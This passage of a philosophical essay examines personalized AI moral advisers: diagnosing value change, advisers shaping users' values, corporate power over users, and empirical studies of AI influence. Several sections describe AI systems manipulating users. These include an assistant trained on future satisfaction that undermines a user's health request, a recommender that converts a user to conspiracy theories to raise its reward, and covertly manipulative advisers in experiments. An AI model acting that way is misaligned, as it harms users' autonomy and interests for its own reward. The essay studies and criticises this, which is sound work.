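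The vegetarian's instruction needs much less justification because it doesn't force her to do anything. She can still eat the stew, and at worst she gets a reminder and a delay before the adviser updates its files. An instruction that let the adviser cancel her restaurant bookings would need a stronger justification.

She can also choose a trigger that anyone could check. A clinician has to judge whether a patient has lost capacity, but the adviser only needs to know whether she is at a meal. The adviser can therefore follow her instruction without deciding whether her values have changed, which is a big advantage over making a diagnosis on the spot.

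But the instruction depends on how well she knew her own values when she wrote it. If she has never cared about animals, it will protect a value she doesn't have. *Addressing Akrasia in Childhood, Adolescent and Young Adult Cancer Survivors* mentions Ulysses contracts as a possible response to akrasia in medicine, but also asks doctors to consider whether patients who don't follow medical advice are acting on deeply felt values that put fulfilment now above results later. A survivor who skips a check-up to go sailing may not be weak-willed. An advance instruction should therefore expire or come up for review, so that it delays a change of values without preventing one.

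### Questions only the person can answer

Some philosophers doubt that an adviser can extrapolate a person's values to new situations at all. Queloz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of AI Moral Advisors*, argues that matters of value do not form a system, and that this limits both personalized and general advisers. If you know that Leeds is north of London and Edinburgh is north of Leeds, you can work out that Edinburgh is north of London. But if an adviser knows that the vegetarian puts both animals and courtesy above her own pleasure, it can't work out whether she puts animals above courtesy, which matters when a generous host has cooked meat.

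This affects the diagnosis as well as the advice. When the adviser reminded her at the table of her aim, it may have extrapolated from hundreds of meals at which nobody's feelings were at stake. If she then says that the aim isn't hers, a wrong model is a much better explanation than it would be at her usual canteen. Suppose the adviser had started with probabilities of 40% for a wrong model, 30% for akrasia, 20% for real change and 10% for self-ignorance. After the same calm week, a wrong model would be the most likely explanation, at 55%.

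Queloz also stresses that practical deliberation is personal. The vegetarian has to decide what *she* will do, and a forecast doesn't settle that for her. Queloz, quoted by Lang, objects that a personalized model "seeks to predict what the agent must decide". According to Queloz, *Against Personalized AI Moral Advisors* (Leuenberger, 2025) takes the personal nature of deliberation as a reason to prefer general advisers to personalized ones. A general adviser can list what people have said for and against eating a host's food without predicting her answer. In *AI 'can stunt the skills necessary for independent self-creation'*, Leuenberger warns that people who constantly use AI to find the music, career or candidate they like may forget how to do it themselves.

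Lang accepts that such decisions belong to the person, but replies that the objection applies only to an adviser that dictates her aspirations or tells her how to act. In co-reasoning, the adviser can remind her of past commitments and point out that she faces a hard choice, but she still has to choose. He adds that if Callard is right, deliberation can't resolve an intrinsic conflict, so the person must decide it.

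The reply successfully answers the charge that the adviser takes over her decisions. But the inference from Callard is too quick, because Callard thinks a decision can at most start the process of ending such a conflict.

Lang's reply also makes the diagnosis harder. If some conflicts have no answer until the person decides them, then on the evening of the stew there may have been no fact about whether the vegetarian put animals above courtesy. In that case none of the four explanations would be right, and an adviser that divided 100% of its probability among them would wrongly assume that one was. It would do better to tell her that she seems not to have settled the question and ask her to settle it.

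She could say "I've decided" as an excuse when she already has the spoon in her hand. We can't tell from her past decisions whether it is an excuse, because a new decision doesn't have to match the old ones. But if she has decided that courtesy comes first, that decision also commits her to eating the tripe her aunt cooks at Easter.

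## When the assistant itself changes the user's values

A vegetarian who hasn't decided whether animals or courtesy should come first is easy to influence. If her adviser tells her that she has always been someone who puts her hosts at ease, she may believe it, eat whatever people cook for her over the next year, and become that person. The adviser was only guessing, but anyone who checked a year later would find the guess correct.

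### Descriptions that come true

An adviser that tries to describe a user's values faithfully may help to determine what they are. Lang calls this the Interference Problem. People often give machines more authority than they deserve, a tendency psychologists call automation bias, and Lang thinks they may do so even about their own values. A user who thinks the adviser is smarter than she is, or has seen more of her life than she can remember, may accept a false claim about herself and then live up to it.

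Suppose a man has changed jobs twice in three years, once because his firm closed and once to be near his sick father. His assistant concludes that he values novelty more than security, and tells him so. He is flattered, so he turns down a permanent post and signs a six-month contract abroad. The assistant now has better evidence for its conclusion, but its own remark produced that evidence.

Whether he has also acquired a new value depends on how he feels and reasons. If he says he loves change but lies awake worrying about money, he has a false belief about himself. If he comes to enjoy not knowing where he will live next year, and looks for jobs that offer this, he now values novelty. He would give the adviser the same answer in both cases.

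Lang expects three things to raise the risk. The first is consulting the adviser often and trustingly. Someone who occasionally asks it a question out of curiosity is safer than someone who relies on it like Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease in a thought experiment by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who trusts his notebook as other people trust their memories. The second is the adviser's manner, since it could exploit a user's biases or stir up emotions to motivate her. The third is the user's vulnerability, since someone impressionable and isolated has nobody to tell her that the adviser has misunderstood her.

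An adviser with no influence would be useless, and there is rarely a neutral way to phrase anything. Lang would therefore let users choose how much influence to allow. If they have no strong view, the adviser should be "influentially conservative", keeping to formal text and to factual claims in the least biasing words it can find. Lang admits that consent is a problem, because it is hard to predict how a personalized system will behave with a particular person.

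The conservative setting is sensible, but it deals mainly with the adviser's manner, and a dry, factual tone may even make a user trust the adviser more. The adviser also chooses which facts to mention, and "you have changed jobs twice in three years" suggests a love of novelty unless someone adds the reasons. It would be safer for the adviser to show the man his record and ask him to explain it before offering any explanation of its own.

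Lang adds that advertisers, political campaigns, friends and family influence people's values all the time, mostly without the consent and oversight that a personalized adviser would allow. The comparison is fair, except that advertisers, unlike the assistant, don't usually get to decide whether a customer's values have really changed.

### Who has power over the user

In *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas* (2025), a commentary on Lang's proposal, Queloz approaches it through the "liberalism of fear", the political theorist Judith Shklar's view that a liberal society should put preventing the worst evils ahead of achieving the greatest good. The evil Queloz has in mind is that someone could use personalized advisers to manipulate people who have much less power.

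Part of the critique is that co-reasoning treats adviser and user as equals, although the adviser has superhuman recall. In a passage Lang quotes, Queloz imagines the adviser telling a user that she felt differently on 132 earlier occasions and that her present disavowal is an outlier. She may find this argument hard to resist, even though it doesn't show that the adviser is right.

In a December 2025 reply, Lang agrees, and thinks she *should* find it hard to resist, just as she should if thirty of her closest friends and relatives produced the same evidence.

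The comparison with thirty friends overstates the adviser's evidence. Friends remember separately and notice different things, so their agreement is evidence. A single system recorded the 132 occasions, interpreted them and chose which to mention. If it misread her in the first week, it may have repeated the mistake in every later entry. If it has been telling her what she is like all along, some of the 132 occasions reflect its own influence. Lang's reply works well for messages she wrote before she had an adviser, but less well with each year she spends with one. It would help if she could search the record herself, or make the adviser look for occasions that count against its view.

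Queloz also worries about whoever controls the adviser. Lang answers that the design, if companies honoured it, would rule out interference by third parties. Once the adviser has a user, it would have a "single intake valve" that admits only what she tells it and the data she supplies. Outsiders could then influence her only through the few commitments the adviser needs, such as a view of logic and a theory of value change. Designers could disclose these, for example by advertising a "Callardian" adviser. Lang treats how to make companies comply as a separate question.

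But outsiders influence the adviser before the user starts using it, because a company has already trained the underlying language model on other people's writing and ratings. Letting designers exclude repugnant values, as Lang suggests, would give outsiders another way to influence it.

Compliance is also harder to set aside than Lang suggests. *Dominating Risk Impositions* sets out the republican view of freedom, on which someone is unfree if another person has uncontrolled power to interfere with her options, even if that person is unlikely to use it. A slave with a kind master is therefore still unfree. If a company could rewrite a million advisers overnight, their users would be in its power in this sense even if it never did so. Lang describes an adviser that nobody misuses, but this doesn't answer Queloz's worry unless nobody is in a position to misuse it. Lang also argues that many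 personalized advisers are safer than one system run by the state. This is only partly reassuring, because the advisers are not really separate if they all get their updates from the same company.

*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) describes an assistant that won't let its user buy meat because of norms she doesn't share. If this coerces her, the person or organisation that set the norms is coercing her through the assistant. Lang's adviser can't block a purchase, so open coercion is not the main danger. A user can tell when she is prevented from buying meat, but she may never notice that her adviser has come to favour a particular supermarket slightly more.

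Queloz's commentary proposes three political constraints:

1. Preventing domination takes priority.
2. The public must be able to contest the norms on which advisers operate.
3. Advisers must recognize that some civic burdens can't be personalized.

Lang accepts the first and supports the second, with reservations about how far "democratic control" should go. He rejects the third because an adviser that pressed Shklar's political outlook on users who didn't share it would no longer be personalized.

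The third constraint answers a worry that personalization turns injustices into projects of self-improvement. Suppose a warehouse worker wants to be more patient with her children, and her employer changes her shifts at a day's notice. An adviser might teach her breathing exercises when she needs the staff to demand regular hours. Lang replies that this depends on the user, since someone with political aspirations could use the adviser to pursue them. That shows the problem isn't inevitable, but an adviser whose whole purpose is to bring a person closer to who she wants to be will tend to look for things to change in her. The worker's adviser could at least mention that her colleagues have the same complaint. That seems compatible with personalization, since it is a fact about her situation rather than a creed.

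### When changing people pays

A system can also learn to influence people without anyone intending it. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine a woman with health problems who asks her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Its developers trained it to maximize her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries achieves this better than constantly encouraging her to eat well. It soothes her, and she goes back to fast food and ends up truly satisfied.

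In the usual mathematical model of such systems, one fixed reward function scores everything that happens. Carroll and colleagues let it vary with the person's "cognitive state", which they write as θ and which covers anything that affects her evaluations, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. When the world is in state s and the assistant takes action a, both can change:

(s, θ) → (s′, θ′)

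The reward for this step is R_θ(s, a, s′) if she judges it by the values she had before, and R_θ′(s, a, s′) if she judges it by the values she has now. A case is "normatively ambiguous" when no course of action is best by every reward function she could come to have. Someone then has to decide which of those functions to judge by.

In their simplest example, a recommender system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first he never wants to see them, but seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist who always wants more. The first showing scores −100 because Bob still has his original values, and each later one scores 100. If leaving him alone scores 0, showing him conspiracy theories every time totals −100 after one step, 0 after two, 100 after three and 800 after ten. A system that maximizes the sum of Bob's reactions as they occur will therefore convert him whenever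 it plans at least three steps ahead.

Carroll and colleagues also adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In it, a character named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. He would need encouragement to become one, and he would hate being one. An assistant that serves his original ambition will make him a poet and keep him one, however miserable he gets.

They compare eight answers to the question of whose preferences should count:

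| Whose preferences count | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | The system converts Bob if it plans three steps ahead |
| The person's at the end | It converts him even if it plans only one step ahead |
| The person's at the start | It makes Derek a poet, and if Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist it keeps him one |
| Those the person would have had without the system | It can't help him improve on how he would have developed anyway, and it can still push Derek into poetry |
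| The person's at each moment, provided the system doesn't alter how they develop | In most of the examples it may only do nothing |
| The person's right now, ignoring the future | It can still influence him, for instance with clickbait that costs it his trust later |
| One set that somebody considers correct | Somebody has to choose the set, and pursuing it may change the person's preferences to different ones |
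| Those of every self the person could become | It may act only if none of them would rather it had done nothing, so it leaves Bob alone |

Most of these answers reward the system for influence the person may not want, and the cautious ones leave it with little or nothing to do. Pettigrew's weighted average of past, present and future values would also reward such influence, because an assistant that gives weight to a user's future self can raise the score by making that self easier to please.

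Planning over a shorter period helps prevent some kinds of influence but not others. A system that plans only one step ahead has no incentive to spend a month changing a user's tastes, but it also doesn't account for the trust it will lose by showing that user clickbait. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored planning over longer periods partly to avoid clickbait.

The model doesn't show which influence is bad. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same rewards can also describe a case in which the influence seems welcome. For example, a boy might hate the idea of piano lessons but want them every week once he has had a few, and his rewards would be the same as Bob's. To tell the two cases apart, we need to know how each change came about, and the rewards alone don't contain that information. Criteria of legitimacy are meant to address this question.

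Lang's adviser faces a version of the same problem, because it tries to narrow the distance between who the user is and who she wants to be. It could do this by helping her live up to her aspirations or by talking her into lower ones. For example, if she wants to write a novel and hasn't started, it could persuade her to want only to keep a diary. Lang's rule that the adviser shouldn't accept changes without good reasons offers some protection, but the adviser might have supplied the reasons. It would be better to judge the adviser by whether the user gets closer to aspirations she formed without its help, at least until she has an independent reason to revise them.

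Carroll and colleagues doubt that the best behaviour can be defined when preferences change, but they are cautiously optimistic about finding acceptable behaviour. People manage to help friends whose values are changing, and they do it without a general theory. But a friend usually has less to gain from the change than a company that sells subscriptions to an assistant.

### Limits on influence

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) starts from the view that an assistant can't avoid shaping what people want. Even asking about preferences can change them. People are more willing to accept a medical treatment when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, though the odds are the same. Schools and public health campaigns also shape preferences on purpose, often with good reason. A ban on influence would therefore be impossible and undesirable.

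Kanwal and Tran divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values. The layers help describe what an assistant has changed. Getting someone to want a pizza this evening is much less serious than getting her to stop caring about honesty, even if the change in appetite shows up sooner in her behaviour.

One proposal is to govern how preferences develop over time instead of just satisfying them. Under it, a person's values should stay coherent, have a sound basis in knowledge, and be ones she endorses on reflection. Limits should prevent the assistant from manipulating her, and its influence should leave her empowered when the future is uncertain.

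The limits are stated so briefly that they leave most of the difficult terms undefined. Requiring a sound basis in knowledge would protect Bob, because conspiracy theories are mostly false. It wouldn't protect the man who came to love novelty, because a taste for short contracts isn't true or false. The later Bob would endorse his new values and the earlier Bob wouldn't, so requiring endorsement brings back the question of whose judgment counts.

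Coherence may even count against good changes. Huck is less coherent once he begins to care about Jim than when he believed what the adults told him, and an aspirant is often at odds with herself for years, while members of a strict cult can be very coherent. The limit is more attractive if it means that the whole course of a life should make sense, but then it needs a standard for what makes sense, such as Taylor's idea of a gain in understanding.

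Empowerment is perhaps the most useful of the limits, because an observer can check part of it without knowing what the person values. An assistant that leaves her with her savings, her friends and the ability to cancel her subscription has kept more of her options open than one that doesn't. But somebody still has to decide which options matter, because people who marry or take religious vows give up many on purpose.

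### What researchers have measured

Few of the main studies of how AI influences its users measure values. Rahman and colleagues did so in an experiment and found that a short conversation with a chatbot moved people towards self-interested values, though the effect had nearly gone one task later. Participants rated how much they resembled the people in a series of short descriptions. The researchers subtracted each participant's average rating from their individual ratings, so the scores show which values a participant put ahead of others, not how highly they rated everything.

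The comparison group read an AI's list of considerations, so the shift came from the conversation itself. People's written advice reused words and ideas from their own conversations. How much they liked or trusted the chatbot didn't predict how far they moved, so an adviser can't tell whether it has influenced someone by asking what she thinks of it.

Deliberate influence may last longer. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which people talked for five minutes with a chatbot instructed to change their moral judgments. The change lasted two weeks, while neutral chats had no effect. Participants rated the two kinds of chatbot about equally likeable and convincing. But a judgment about one case can change while the values behind it stay the same.

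In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 233 people to a neutral AI adviser, one that covertly steered them towards harmful options, or one that also used explicit psychological tactics. In financial decisions, about 60% of those with a manipulative adviser shifted towards the harmful option, compared with 36% of those with the neutral one. In emotional decisions, such as how to handle a conflict, the figures were about 42% and 13%. The extra tactics made almost no difference. The study recorded people's choices and how they rated the options, but not their values. Someone who buys a bad product because an adviser misled her about it may still want the same things as before.

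The largest source on ordinary use is *Who's in Charge?*, an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude by researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and elsewhere. They looked for three ways a conversation could disempower a user, and illustrate them with someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. The assistant might distort her beliefs by convincing her that the forest is scrubland. It might distort her value judgment by pressuring her to rank economic needs above the environment when that isn't her own view. Or it might distort her action by writing a public comment for her that doesn't express what she thinks.

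The researchers flagged a *potential* for value judgment distortion when a user delegated moral or other value judgments to the assistant, but they didn't count genuine moral learning. Severe potential for distorted beliefs, the most common severe problem, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, or fewer than 1,500 of those analysed. Severe potential for value judgment distortion was rarer still. Problems were more common in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health. In some, the assistant called a user's partner or relative "toxic" or "narcissistic" without asking what the user cared about.

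These figures don't show how many people's values changed. The researchers saw single conversations and usually couldn't observe what a user valued beforehand or did afterwards. A few users came back to say they regretted sending a message the assistant had written, and one said "it wasn't me". Their regret is good evidence that they did something that didn't fit their values, but not that their values changed, because a user whose values had changed would probably not have complained.

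Her approval wouldn't show that nothing was wrong, either. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Such conversations also seem to have become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the researchers don't know why, and the mix of people who submit ratings may have changed. Developers who train assistants on such ratings may be rewarding the influence that Carroll and colleagues describe.

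*LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes requests for a verdict from requests for help in reaching one. A user who asks "Why do I keep procrastinating?" treats the model as an oracle on her own motives, whereas one who asks for common reasons why people procrastinate can make the diagnosis herself. In about 68,000 messages from two public collections, more than 90% of the requests about understanding people or judging conduct were for a verdict. Requests about what to do were more evenly split.

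Fifty-two people also let the researchers analyse their chat histories, about 140,000 messages going back as far as December 2022. For a given person, the odds that a personal question asked for a verdict rose by about 40% a year. Such requests stayed roughly level as a share of all messages, partly because people asked the models to write fewer personal messages for them. The researchers had chosen people who already used AI for personal matters, so the trend may be weaker among other people.

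Participants underestimated how often they asked for verdicts, and many were unhappy when they found out. In data from another study of 1,015 people, those who had talked to flattering or biased models asked for verdicts more often. These findings are about what people ask for, and a chat history may not show whether they follow the answer. Someone can ask an AI whether to leave her husband, for example, and then ignore what it says.

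Cheng and colleagues point out that people have long consulted oracles, and that the benefit often lay in their own reaction to the answer. Someone who tosses a coin to choose between two flats, and is disappointed by the result, has found out which one she wanted. Unlike a coin, a language model can usually argue for its answer. An adviser would leave more room for the person's own reaction by offering two or three explanations of their behaviour and asking which seemed wrong. The man who had changed jobs twice might then have remembered that he moved the second time for his father.
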